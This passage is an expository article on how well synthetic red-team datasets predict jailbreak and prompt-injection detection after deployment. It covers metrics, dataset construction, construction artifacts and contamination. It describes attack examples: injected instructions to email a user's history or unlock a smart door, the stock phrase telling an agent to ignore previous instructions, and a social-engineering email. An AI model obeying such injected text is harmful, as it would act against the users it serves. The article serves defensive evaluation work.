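# How well synthetic red-team datasets predict attack detection in deployment

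## What a detection benchmark is asked to predict

A synthetic red-team dataset is a collection of attacks on an AI system that people or programs wrote to test it. Developers run these datasets against their safeguards, which are the components around an AI model meant to stop misuse or attack. They usually summarize the outcome as one figure, such as 84% of attacks caught. That figure measures detection only on the dataset, but most people who quote it want to know what share of attacks the same safeguard will catch after release, when strangers send their own.

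The detection rates on a benchmark and in deployment can be similar or very different. The gap depends on which attacks the dataset includes, what traces its makers left in them, what harmless traffic they are compared with, where the alarm threshold is set, and what attackers do once they notice the safeguard.

### Detectors and the attacks they look for

Most safeguards that developers test this way are detectors, which label an input, an output or a whole exchange as an attack or as harmless. Detectors have four common designs.

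The simplest detector is a text classifier, such as Meta's PromptGuard 2, which uses a small language model to read a message and return a score. A guard model, such as Meta's Llama Guard, does the same job with a larger language model retrained for moderation. Both read only text, while a probe reads activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. Since the model produces those numbers anyway, a probe adds almost no computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best of them performed about as well as a full language model at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

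The last design is a full language model acting as a judge, with a written instruction to decide whether a message is an attack. A judge's results are sensitive to how the instruction is worded. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested four versions of the instruction on one model. Detection of one attack type ranged from 11% to 93%, and false alarms ranged from 1.4% to 18.9%. Operators can also combine designs. Kramár and colleagues got their lowest error when a probe classified the clear cases and passed about 8% of the traffic to a language model, though the error bars were wide.

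Two kinds of attack matter most. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model produce what its developer has trained or told it to refuse. For example, if a bakery's chatbot has been told to keep a recipe secret, a customer might ask it for a story in which a baker recites the recipe. An indirect prompt injection hides instructions in material that the model reads while working for someone other than the attacker. One item in Fomin's test collection is a laptop's product description that contains a request to email the user's search history to a stranger. The user may never see such instructions. Many datasets also count undisguised harmful requests as attacks.

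### Reading the scores

The usual measures all come from one table of counts. In this invented example, a detector has processed 1,000 messages, 100 of them attacks.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless messages | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Suppose a detector checks 1,000 messages, of which 100 are attacks, and flags 80 of the attacks and 45 of the 900 harmless messages. Its detection rate, the share of attacks it flags, is 80%. Its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless messages it flags, is 5%. Prevalence, the share of all traffic that is an attack, is 10%. Precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks, is 80 out of 125, or 64%. Precision falls as attacks get rarer, while the detection rate does not depend on prevalence. Low precision is a problem in practice. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction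 Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), classifiers that were given only the prompt reached a precision of 0.46 to 0.49, so more than half of the exchanges they blocked were safe.

Most detectors return a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which the score raises an alarm. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also detects fewer attacks. The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. The area under this curve, the AUC, equals the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless message. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

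AUC is convenient for research because it needs no threshold, but operators do need one, and two detectors with the same AUC can perform differently at the threshold they choose. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, for example, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction after the user's message and read the probe at that point. Asking the model to sort the message into "malicious" or "benign" raised the AUC by 3.8 points on one model, and asking it to sort into the meaningless classes "A" and "B" raised it by 3.6. At a threshold that allowed only 1% false alarms, however, the meaningful labels caught more attacks, though David and Fomin call this measurement noisy. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) explains that such a difference can arise when a detector ranks attacks above harmless text on average but still scores many of them below a cautious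 threshold.

### Ecological, external and predictive validity

People often complain that a test that feels artificial lacks ecological validity. The psychologist Egon Brunswik coined the term in the 1940s to mean, specifically, the correlation between a cue and the thing it indicates. *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience* gives the example of someone using grey hair to guess a stranger's age. The ecological validity of grey hair is its correlation with actual age. How heavily the observer relies on it is a separate correlation, and the two can differ. The same is true of a detector and a phrase like "ignore previous instructions", which may correlate much more strongly with attacks in a test set than in ordinary mail.

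Brunswik also argued for what he called representative design, in which psychologists would sample situations as well as subjects. *Keep it real* recounts that he saw a double standard in how they carefully sampled their subjects from a population but picked the stimuli by hand. According to Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, later writers conflated representative design with ecological validity, which gradually took on its present meaning of the degree to which test conditions and materials represent those in which someone will use the result.

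Researchers now often judge synthetic data by whether the items look real. For *AvalancheBench*, Kłeczek, Zhao and colleagues (2026) generated business records, showed experts pairs of generated and human-made examples, and revised the generator until the experts could barely tell them apart. They chose not to have the experts check how often each kind of item occurred, reasoning that a good system should solve the task at any frequency. That is sensible for a test of data analysis, but an average detection rate also depends on how common each kind of attack is, so perfectly convincing attacks in the wrong proportions still give the wrong average.

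Some critics would drop the term "ecological validity". In *Reasons to Replace Term Ecological Validity*, Pinson, Janowski and Gross (2025) reviewed 118 engineering papers with the phrase in the title or abstract. Of these, 44 never used it again and another 37 used it without defining it. Their main objection is that realism is a property of the method and validity a property of the result, and nobody has shown that more realistic methods produce more valid results. Holleman and colleagues ask researchers to name the particular context they care about instead of appealing to "the real world". For a detector, that means specifying the product, users and attackers, which most benchmark reports could do.

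Red-team scores need predictive validity, which is how well a score forecasts results in deployment. External validity is broader and better defined, and concerns whether a finding holds for other people, tasks and situations. The finding that detector A beats detector B could have external validity even if both do much worse after release. A crude dataset whose scores were always ten points too high would have excellent predictive validity, because anyone could subtract the ten points. A realistic dataset would have little if its error varied unpredictably.

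Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, borrows a comparison from medicine, where a drug trial may measure a stand-in such as blood pressure when the real concern is strokes. The stand-in is good evidence only if it predicts strokes in the patients who will take the drug. Kaur writes about models that give harmful answers, but the reasoning carries over if a missed attack takes the place of a harmful answer, and so do the three conditions that Kaur sets for inferring deployment behaviour from a test:

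- The test has enough cases to separate a real difference from luck.
- The cases represent those that will turn up in deployment.
- Good performance extends beyond the exact cases in the test.

More data can satisfy the first condition without helping to meet the other two. If a detector misses every attack of one type, and that type makes up almost none of the test but almost all of the real attacks, the detector can score perfectly on the test and still fail almost completely in use. Kaur points out that without some assumption linking the two sets of cases, a perfect test score puts no limit on the deployment rate.

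Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real chatbot queries. Average similarity was about 0.18 within the benchmarks and under 0.06 between benchmarks and queries. This gap is limited evidence that the benchmarks differ from real attacks, because the queries came from ordinary use, and attacks ought to differ from ordinary use. Kaur acknowledges this and adds that no large public corpus of real attack traffic exists to compare with the benchmarks. There is more evidence on the last condition. Rewording a request in the past tense, translating it, encoding it or wrapping it in role-play has repeatedly got past models that refused the original.

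### Two sources of the gap

If a benchmark says 84% and deployment brings 48%, simple arithmetic can divide the blame. Sort the attacks into types. Each type k has a share w of all attacks and a detection rate d, and the overall detection rate is the sum of w × d over the types. So the gap is

deployment − benchmark = Σ (w_deploy × d_deploy) − Σ (w_bench × d_bench)

Now add and subtract Σ (w_deploy × d_bench), the score that the detector would get if the mix of attacks changed and its rate on each type stayed put. Regrouping gives

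deployment − benchmark = Σ (w_deploy − w_bench) × d_bench + Σ w_deploy × (d_deploy − d_bench)

The left-hand sum is the effect of a different mix of types, and the right-hand sum is the effect of different detection rates within each type. Demographers have used this kind of split since 1955, when Evelyn Kitagawa published it as a way to compare death rates between populations with different age mixes. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) applies the same split to the errors of machine-learning models.

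Here is a case with two types (again invented).

| | Share in benchmark | Share in deployment | Rate in benchmark | Rate in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Indirect prompt injections | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The benchmark detection rate is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.84. With the deployment shares and the same per-type rates, it is 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.565, so the change in attack mix alone lowers detection by 27.5 percentage points. If the per-type rates also fall to 0.90 and 0.30, detection drops another 8.5 points, to 0.48.

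The exact division depends on the choice of reference. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) describes Kitagawa's version, which weights each part by the average of the two populations. That version would attribute 28.75 points to the mix and 7.25 to the rates. The version above has the practical advantage that an evaluator who can estimate the deployment shares can compute its mix term before release, because that term uses only benchmark rates. Computing the rate term requires labelled attacks from deployment.

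Both terms also depend on how finely the evaluator sorts the attacks. If "indirect prompt injection" includes both emails and code comments, and attackers move from one to the other, the shift will show up as a falling rate even though the detector catches each as often as before. An attack type missing from the benchmark is a harder problem because it has no benchmark rate to put into the formula. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) compares the two sets of rates on one common distribution of inputs. With that method, attacks with no counterpart in the benchmark would need a separate estimate.

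### Three claims a score may support

People use detection scores to rank detectors, estimate average detection rates, and bound the worst case, and each of these uses needs different evidence.

A change of mix can alter how detectors rank, because it affects some more than others. Ranking looks like the least demanding prediction because an error that affects all detectors equally doesn't change their order. Fomin measured Llama Guard and his own probe at similar false-alarm rates (3.0% and 3.7%). The last two columns below apply the shares from the worked example to his results, with plain harmful requests in place of jailbreaks.

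| | Harmful requests | Indirect injections | Average at 80/20 | Average at 30/70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 97.4% | 27.4% | 83.4% | 48.4% |
| Fomin's probe | 64.7% | 53.1% | 62.4% | 56.6% |

Llama Guard scores 21 points higher than the other detector on one mix and 8 points lower on the other. The ranking reverses when harmful requests make up less than about 44% of these attacks. This can happen only because each detector is better on one type of attack, which is a good reason to publish rates by type. Akinrele and Gowda found the same instability with other detectors. Large neural text models did best on two of their test settings, but a simple word-based model did about as well on a third, which focused on harmless text that resembles an attack.

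To estimate average detection, both the shares and the rates must be correct, or the size of their errors must be known. The 80/20 column may summarize a benchmark accurately and still mislead anyone who uses it to plan for missed attacks.

The average detection rate is of little use for predicting the worst case, because attackers choose which attacks to send. In the worked example, the detector has a detection rate of at most 0.40 against someone who sends only indirect prompt injections. The lowest rate in a benchmark is therefore an upper bound on worst-case detection, and an attack outside the benchmark may be detected even less often. Kramár and colleagues, whose work contributed to probes now running in Gemini, cut average error considerably but report that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the safeguard.

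## How synthetic and recombined attack datasets are made

Benchmark builders choose the mix of attacks, usually without a record of real attacks to copy, and make several other choices that affect the score. They tend to follow the same steps in the same order. They list the harms or attacker goals to cover, write a request for each, and vary the wording. They then put each attack in a carrier, the chat message, email, web page or tool output that brings it to the model. Finally, they filter the results, label them and add harmless examples.

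Recombined datasets are made by joining existing parts, such as known attack instructions and ordinary emails. Many datasets mix recombined material with newly written attacks.

### Choosing goals and writing requests

Some dataset makers start from written rules. For *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a program that collected more than 150 safety policies from eight fields, including finance, law and education. GPT-4o condensed the policies into over 1,000 rules, and language models with little safety training wrote examples that broke each rule. The dataset, PolyGuard, covers what institutions forbid, which may differ a lot from what attackers try.

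It also means that a low detection rate can reflect a disagreement about what counts as a violation. On the finance examples, IBM's Granite Guardian (3B) caught 86% of violations and Microsoft's Azure Content Safety caught none. Kang and colleagues treat such results as gaps in coverage. For a bank they would be, but a general content filter may not be designed to detect insider trading.

*InjecAgent* tests how agents, which are models that can act through tools such as email or a smart lock, respond to indirect prompt injections. To get attacker goals, Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024) repeatedly showed GPT-4 nine random tools from a list and had it pick one that could hurt the user or expose private data. GPT-4 then wrote the attacker's instruction. Of the 62 instructions, 10 (16%) cause physical harm, for example by unlocking the front door. That share depends on which tools were on the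 list and which ones GPT-4 picked, so it isn't an estimate of how often real attacks aim to cause physical harm.

About 30% of GPT-4's drafts lacked a detail that the tool needed, so Zhan and colleagues added it by hand. For example, they added "for US dollars" to an order to sell 50 units of Bitcoin. This made sense because an agent that stops to ask which currency to use hasn't resisted the attack. But it also means that every attack in the finished dataset includes the details its tool requires, which many real attackers won't know.

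A generator's instructions can also make requests unnaturally complete. In *NodeSyn*, Rashid, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a model write generic medical prompts as a baseline for their own method. Each prompt had to combine a symptom, a demand for specific advice, a reason for urgency and a trick to get past a refusal, though few worried patients would include all four in a request.

### Varying the wording

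The easiest way to enlarge a dataset is to alter finished attacks by template, for example by swapping phrases. The survey *SoK* (2026) found that most jailbreaks still rely on human-devised strategies, which often reuse the same patterns and so are easier to detect.

In one version of the InjecAgent test, every attack begins with the same sentence, which tells the agent to ignore all previous instructions. Adding this sentence roughly doubled the attack success rate against one GPT-4 agent, from 24% to 47%. But a filter that matched the sentence would detect all 1,054 attacks, and Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that developers could easily filter it out.

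Optimization makes the wording of attacks more varied. Kang and colleagues started with a few tricks, such as claiming that the detector's risk categories had changed, then used programs to rewrite the added text repeatedly based on feedback from models. The resulting attacks are harder to catch, but they represent attackers with the patience and access to run a similar process.

### Placing attacks in carriers

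BIPIA, a benchmark of indirect prompt injections, shows how recombination turns a short list into a large dataset. Yi, Kiciman and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*, wrote 125 attack instructions for the test set, 75 for text and 50 for code. They took 400 existing documents, including emails, news articles, tables and programming questions, and inserted the instructions at the beginning, middle or end:

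- Text: 75 instructions × 350 documents × 3 positions = 78,750 prompts
- Code: 50 instructions × 50 documents × 3 positions = 7,500 prompts

The set contains 86,250 prompts, but each text instruction appears in 1,050 of them, so the set provides much less independent evidence than 86,250 unrelated prompts would. The equal split between positions is also a design choice. On the four models that Yi and colleagues used to compare positions, instructions at the end succeeded most often, so an attacker who knew that would put them all there.

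InjecAgent builds its attacks from templates, each with a blank for the attacker's instruction. In one, a user asks for reviews of a dentist, and the tool returns a reviewer's name, a rating and the instruction in place of a comment. Zhan and colleagues made 17 templates and paired each with all 62 instructions, which gives 1,054 attacks. Some pairs are odd, such as one in which an agent opens a note about a project budget and finds only a request to give a friend named Amy permanent access to the smart lock.

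The blank contains only the attack. Zhan and colleagues point out that real attackers could hide the instruction in a believable review. A bare command is probably easier to detect than one in the middle of a complaint about the waiting room.

The carrier also affected success more than the instruction did. Zhan and colleagues measured each one's association with success using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. For attacks that harm the user directly, it was 0.28 for the carrier and 0.18 for the instruction. For data theft, it was 0.31 and 0.20. These figures concern whether agents obeyed, and detectors may behave differently. Still, the benchmark has only 17 carriers compared with 62 instructions, so it has fewer examples of the part that affected success more.

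A model can write more of the attack text. In *Know Thy Enemy*, Chang, Li and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 to write injected instructions for InstruCoT, a method that trains models to refuse them, and placed the instructions in three public datasets. They controlled how far each instruction strayed from the application's purpose by varying whether it stayed in the same field and whether its topic was related. This produces both subtle and obvious attacks, which fixed templates rarely do.

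The trained models resisted between 91% and 98% of attacks on average, depending on the threat. The training and test sets cover the same three threats (changed behaviour, leaked private data and harmful output), although Chang and colleagues note that no specific instruction appears in both. The result is therefore good evidence that the models resist new examples of familiar attacks, but much weaker evidence that they resist unfamiliar ones.

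### Filtering and adding harmless examples

Filtering seems like housekeeping, but it changes what a dataset can estimate. The organizers of LLMail-Inject, a public contest in prompt injection, received 461,640 submissions and reduced them to 208,095 distinct prompts. Removing duplicates is sensible for training a detector. It also erases how often people sent each attack, which an estimate of average detection needs. (Contest frequencies would be a poor guide anyway, since people resubmit the same text to different levels.)

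Many attack collections have no harmless examples. In Fomin's collection, the sets from InjecAgent and LLMail-Inject consist entirely of attacks. An evaluator who wants a false-alarm rate must take harmless text from elsewhere, and a detector may then learn to recognize the source of the text instead of the attack. JailbreakDB, a compilation released with *SoK* (2025), combines 445,752 jailbreaks from 48 sources with 1,094,122 harmless prompts from 14 sources. Attacks make up 29% of JailbreakDB, but this share doesn't measure how common attacks are in any product.

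Kang and colleagues generated a harmless counterpart to each attack by having a model rewrite it to keep the topic but comply with the rule. This is a demanding test of whether a detector can identify intent, but most ordinary traffic is about other topics.

### Collecting attacks through contests

Contests collect attacks written by people instead of generated ones. In *LLMail-Inject*, a contest that Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) ran in two phases over five months, 839 people tried to trick a simulated email assistant. Nearly all were trying to make it send the word "confirmation" to a given address. One successful email reads like a note from a stressed colleague, who says the boss is yelling and offers pizza and beer for a quick confirmation.

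Emails like that are hard to catch with a detector that looks for stock phrases. Among the first-phase emails that triggered the assistant's email tool, Microsoft's text classifier detected 60%, while a language model judge detected 99.4%. The contest attacks succeeded 32% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, compared with under 5% for attacks in earlier benchmarks. Human authorship may not explain all of that difference, because the participants had prizes, feedback and time to adapt to the safeguards.

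Gandalf is an online game from the security company Lakera in which players try to make a model reveal a password. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 players in about five weeks. Lakera's *DEFCON Welcomes Mosscap* introduced a spin-off for visitors to the DEF CON hacker conference. Lakera's *Gandalf* collection also lists about 279,000 entries from the spin-off.

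In all three contests, the organizers chose the goal and participants faced no penalty for failing. A criminal picks a target for profit and may lose an account after a clumsy attempt. Pfister and colleagues acknowledge that password extraction is a narrow task. Contest data is therefore more useful for estimating how well a detector catches one type of attack than how common each type will be in deployment.

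### Labelling by construction

Most synthetic items count as attacks because someone made them as attacks. This labelling by construction takes little effort, is consistent, and avoids disputes over individual cases, but an item keeps its label even if no current model would obey it.

All 86,250 of BIPIA's test prompts count as attacks, but the 25 models that Yi and colleagues tested obeyed about 12% of them on average, from 5% for the most resistant model to 31% for GPT-4. Some of the attacks would do little damage even if they worked. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) divides a sample of BIPIA attacks into 60 with harmful content, such as scams, and 150 that only change the form of the answer, such as by making the model reply in emoji or another language. Both groups are prompt injections under the usual definition.

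Labelling by construction, which counts a prompt as an attack because it was written as one, can raise the measured detection rate. For example, a dataset might contain 100 attacks, 80 of which are crude and never work. A detector that catches 76 of those 80 but only 8 of the 20 that work has a detection rate of 84% on the whole set and 40% on the working attacks. Pfister and colleagues raise this concern, arguing that judging attacks by intent makes safeguards look too good. They label a Gandalf attack by whether the player got the password.

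Counting every attempt as an attack can also make a detector look worse than it is. In the first phase of LLMail-Inject, safeguards flagged about 183,000 of the 362,000 emails that reached the assistant (roughly 50%). They flagged about 34,000 of the roughly 41,000 that triggered the email tool (83%). Abdelnabi and colleagues see a trade-off in which wording that evades detection is also less likely to make the model act. The counts pool several safeguards, including one that never flags anything, so neither percentage is the detection rate of a single detector, and some of the gap may come from the pooling.

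Labelling by success also has a drawback, because the label depends on the model. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed contest attacks on newer systems, 58% worked on GPT-4o and about 23% on GPT-5 with high reasoning. A dataset labelled by success on one model would therefore contain different attacks from one labelled on the other. The best practice is probably to keep the constructed label, record which models each attack worked on, and report detection under both labels.

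### The same guard models on three datasets

Rashid and colleagues show how much dataset design can change a result when the topic and the detectors stay the same. They compared three sets of queries about self-harm. The human-written set came from an earlier study of suicidal posts on social media. A model wrote the generic synthetic set from a policy definition and a short request for test queries. The third set came from their own method, NodeSyn, which generates queries from a detailed tree of topics and adds occupations, countries and social groups that a model finds in published sources.

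Four mainstream models answered the queries. Three unnamed guard models then classified the queries alone and, separately, each query together with its answer. The upper half of the table gives the share of queries they flagged, and the lower half gives the violation rate, the share of query-and-answer pairs they classified as unsafe.

| | Human-written | Generic synthetic | NodeSyn |
|---|---|---|---|
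| **Queries flagged** | | | |
| Guard A | 70.4% | 64.4% | 27.1% |
| Guard B | 86.3% | 88.8% | 43.7% |
| Guard C | 59.7% | 98.0% | 52.9% |
| **Violation rate** | | | |
| Guard A | 0.07% | 0.19% | 0.56% |
| Guard B | 2.08% | 4.16% | 4.21% |
| Guard C | 0.60% | 0.56% | 1.44% |

If every query counts as an attack, the upper half gives detection rates. Guard B's rate is 86% on one set and 44% on another. The ranking also changes between sets, with Guard C the best of the three on generic queries and the worst on human-written ones.

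Rashid and colleagues conclude that the guards have critical deficiencies. They may be right, but the labels make this hard to verify. Many NodeSyn queries are written from the viewpoint of researchers or healthcare professionals. If a nurse asks how to assess the severity of an injury, a guard may be right to allow the question, but the evaluation counts this as an error because the question came from a pipeline for unsafe queries.

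The violation rates have a similar problem. NodeSyn has the highest rate under all three guards, though for Guard B the lead over generic queries is tiny. A separate language model used as a rater judged about 16% of the NodeSyn answers unsafe, far more than any guard did. Part of that gap exists because the rater could mark an answer as risky for leaving out sources of help, while Guard C's policy prohibited content that causes harm, such as instructions for suicide. Human reviewers also found rater errors in 8.6% of the 700 self-harm and medical advice cases they checked.

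None of this makes NodeSyn's queries more representative than the others. Rashid and colleagues designed them to find failures, and a dataset can get better at that while becoming less like real traffic. If someone deleted every query in the human-written set that the models answered safely, the failure rate would rise to 100%, but the remaining queries would be a worse sample of what people write. Adding a third level of detail to NodeSyn's topic tree raised the average self-harm failure rate from 13.8% to 16.5%, though real users' behaviour hadn't changed. The human-written set isn't a reliable standard either, because people post on social media for different reasons than they use a chatbot.

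### What synthetic data does well

Synthetic data is still often the best material available for finding weaknesses. Some harms are so rare or so serious that waiting for real examples would be irresponsible. The first attack an operator sees on a smart lock might be one that succeeds, but the operator can test hundreds of synthetic attacks before launch.

Designing a dataset's coverage also makes failures easier to locate, because the examples are already sorted, whereas someone would have to sort real messages first. Each PolyGuard item belongs to a known rule, and each NodeSyn query is labeled with its topic and user group. Rashid and colleagues could therefore trace most of the unsafe medical answers to questions about malpractice liability and emergency protocols.

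Synthetic data can also protect people's privacy. Pfister and colleagues had to search their game data for personal information and remove the prompts that contained it, and private conversations about self-harm would be much more sensitive. Generating such conversations also spares workers from imagining and writing them all.

Synthetic attacks are also faster to produce. LLMail-Inject took months to collect, but once Abdelnabi and colleagues had listed the techniques that worked, GPT-5.4 wrote 500 new attacks from that list. Without any rounds of revision, 90 succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini and 10 against GPT-5.2. A developer can repeat this kind of test every time a safeguard changes.

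Recombination also allows controlled experiments. Yi and colleagues put the same instruction at three different positions in the same document, so they could tell that position itself affected success. Logs of real attacks rarely allow this kind of comparison because attackers tend to change several things at once.

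## Construction artifacts and how to find them

Recombined datasets are useful for controlled experiments because their examples are so similar, but detectors can exploit that similarity. Fomin's test collection includes 10,114 attempts to extract a password, nearly all from the Mosscap game. He put the same instruction before each one, telling the model it has a secret password and must never reveal it. Every item in this set counts as an attack, so a detector could catch them all by looking for that instruction and ignoring whatever the player typed.

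A construction artifact is a trace of how a dataset was made that reveals an example's label without revealing an attack. Artifacts matter most when a source contains only attacks or only harmless text, because anything that identifies the source then reveals the label. Of the 17 datasets in Fomin's main tests, six contain only attacks and five contain only harmless text. The harmless emails come from Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, while about 10,000 attack emails come from the LLMail-Inject contest, held more than 20 years later. A detector could separate the two by topic and vocabulary without responding to the injections.

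Based on the sizes and attack shares of Fomin's datasets, someone who knew only which dataset an item came from could label it correctly about 90% of the time by always guessing that dataset's more common label.

### Training on all datasets but one

Fomin used the collection, which has about 105,000 items from 18 datasets (he later merged two), to measure how much the usual test overestimates detectors. His detectors are linear probes, which add up a model's activations using learned weights. The usual test, five-fold cross-validation, shuffles the items into five parts and tests each part with a probe trained on the other four. Every dataset, along with its artifacts, therefore appears in both the training and the test data. In leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, Fomin instead tested each dataset with a probe trained on all the others.

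With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 under leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, where the probe is trained without data from the test dataset. Fomin repeated the comparison with three other models and found drops of 8.0 to 16.5 points across the four. Cross-validation also hid the differences between models. Their AUCs were within 0.003 of each other under cross-validation but ranged from 0.829 to 0.920 under leave-one-dataset-out evaluation.

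A dataset's official test split doesn't solve the problem if the training split comes from the same source. Six of the datasets have official test splits, and Fomin compared accuracy on those splits with accuracy when he held out the whole dataset from training.

| Dataset | Official test split | Whole dataset held out | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
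| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns use different samples from each dataset, so the gaps are approximate, but they vary far too much for anyone to correct a score by subtracting a fixed amount. Results also depend on the model. When InjecAgent was held out, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of InjecAgent's attacks, while the probe on the smallest model, Qwen-3.5-2B, caught none.

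Artifacts probably don't explain the whole drop. Holding out Mosscap removes its artifacts from the training data, but it also removes the only dataset devoted to password extraction, so the probe has fewer genuine examples to learn from. Pooling may also contribute to the drop. A dataset with only one label has no AUC of its own, so Fomin pooled scores from separately trained probes, whose scales may not match.

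Single-label sources are not the only cause of the gap. It still averaged 12.5 points on five datasets that mix attacks with harmless text, excluding BIPIA, which is 95% attacks in Fomin's version. Knowing a text's source is less useful for predicting its label in these datasets, but each dataset still has its own patterns of wording and labelling, which a probe can learn from one part of the dataset and apply to the rest.

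### Looking for shortcuts inside the detector

To test whether activations carry information about the source, Fomin trained a classifier to predict which of 18 datasets each item came from. It was right 96.6% of the time using features from a sparse autoencoder, compared with 89.1% using raw activations and 5.6% for random guessing. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses activations as a long list of features, few of them active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognizable concept, such as role-play.

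A detector may not use all the information available to it, so Fomin also examined the weights of an attack detector built on the same features. He trained it once on everything and once without each dataset, then calculated how much of each feature's weight survived in the worst case:

r_j = min over i of [ w_j(without dataset i) ÷ w_j(with all datasets) ]

Here w_j is the weight on feature j, and r_j is its retention. Suppose a feature has a weight of 4.0 with all the data. Leaving out any one of most of the datasets lowers the weight only to about 3.8, but leaving out one particular dataset lowers it to 0.12. The feature's retention is 0.12 ÷ 4.0 = 0.03, so nearly all its apparent value depended on that dataset. A negative retention means that the feature switched from indicating attacks to indicating harmless text, or the reverse.

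Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By this standard, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights (28%) were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B, and 44% were on Gemma-3-27B. The Llama figure ranges from 14% to 56% as the cut-off moves from 0.3 to 0.7, so it is better evidence that shortcuts exist than of how common they are. Six of the 14 would have looked like good attack features to someone who checked only how often they were active on attacks and on harmless text. One of them kept 3% of its weight when Fomin removed the jayavibhav dataset.

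When Fomin removed all 14 shortcuts, the average AUC on mixed datasets only fell from 0.867 to 0.866, apparently because other features carried much the same information. He explicitly doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the poor results on unseen datasets.

He also tried seven standard fixes, with moderate tuning. The table gives the change in overall performance on held-out datasets.

| Fix | Change (points) |
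|---|---|
| Penalize the detector if a second classifier can name the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Give items from large datasets less weight | −1.0 |
| Do the same more gently | −0.5 |
| Balance the attack categories | −0.8 |
| Balance attacks and harmless text | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| Remove the shortcut features (on Gemma-3-27B) | +0.7 |

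The second row is the most informative. Removing the directions that identify the dataset raised accuracy on LLMail-Inject by 21.4 points and lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4, while removing 16 random directions changed performance by only 0.02 points. The dataset-identifying directions therefore also contain some of what the probe needs to recognize attacks. If the two kinds of information overlap this much, an evaluator can't count on removing the artifacts without also removing information the probe needs.

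### Public prompts, new prompts and contamination

A developer's training data may also contain the test prompts or close copies of them. This contamination would raise scores on public benchmarks even if the benchmarks had no artifacts. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 he wrote for the study. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Young thinks contamination may be the reason.

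By Young's totals, the public set has 500 harmless prompts and the new set has ten. A guard such as Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B, which allowed 97% of harmless prompts but caught only 22% of attacks, would be less accurate on any set with a larger share of attacks, even if the attacks were familiar. Young's totals also give approximate detection rates, shown below as ranges that allow for every possible result on the new set's ten harmless prompts.

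| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Detection, public | Detection, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–45% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Qwen3Guard and WildGuard caught far fewer of the new attacks than of the public ones. Llama Guard's accuracy fell by 26 points, but its detection rate fell much less because it was already missing nearly four in five public attacks. Granite Guardian had the smallest fall in accuracy, and Young suggests it may be a better choice where operators expect new attacks. Its detection rate is stable but poor, at about one half.

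Contamination could explain the remaining falls, but the new prompts differ from the public ones in more than age. Just over half of them present the request as business or research. One public prompt asks for a script that hijacks a computer to mine cryptocurrency, while in one of the new prompts, someone who claims to work for a vendor asks how to access the vendor database. Young's examples of new attacks also include a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which many people would call harmless. His annotators agreed closely on the labels, but they may have assumed an intent that isn't in the text.

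Young acknowledges that he may have favoured styles he expected to succeed, and that differences in style or in the guards' abilities could explain the gap. The small sample is a lesser concern, because its margin of error is about 8 points, while Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell by 57 points.

Attacks also aren't easy to catch just because they have been published. Across all the guards, the error rate was 57% on jailbreaks that people had shared online in 2022 and 2023, compared with 9% to 28% on the categories of JailbreakBench, a standard benchmark. Qwen3Guard did well even though most of the public attacks came from jailbreak collections on which other guards did poorly. Its developers may have trained it on those collections, or it may be better at recognizing that style of attack.

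An evaluator could test this by writing new prompts in the style of the public ones. If detection fell on those too, contamination would be the more likely explanation. If detection stayed high, the style or difficulty of Young's prompts would be more likely.

### Earlier cases in network security

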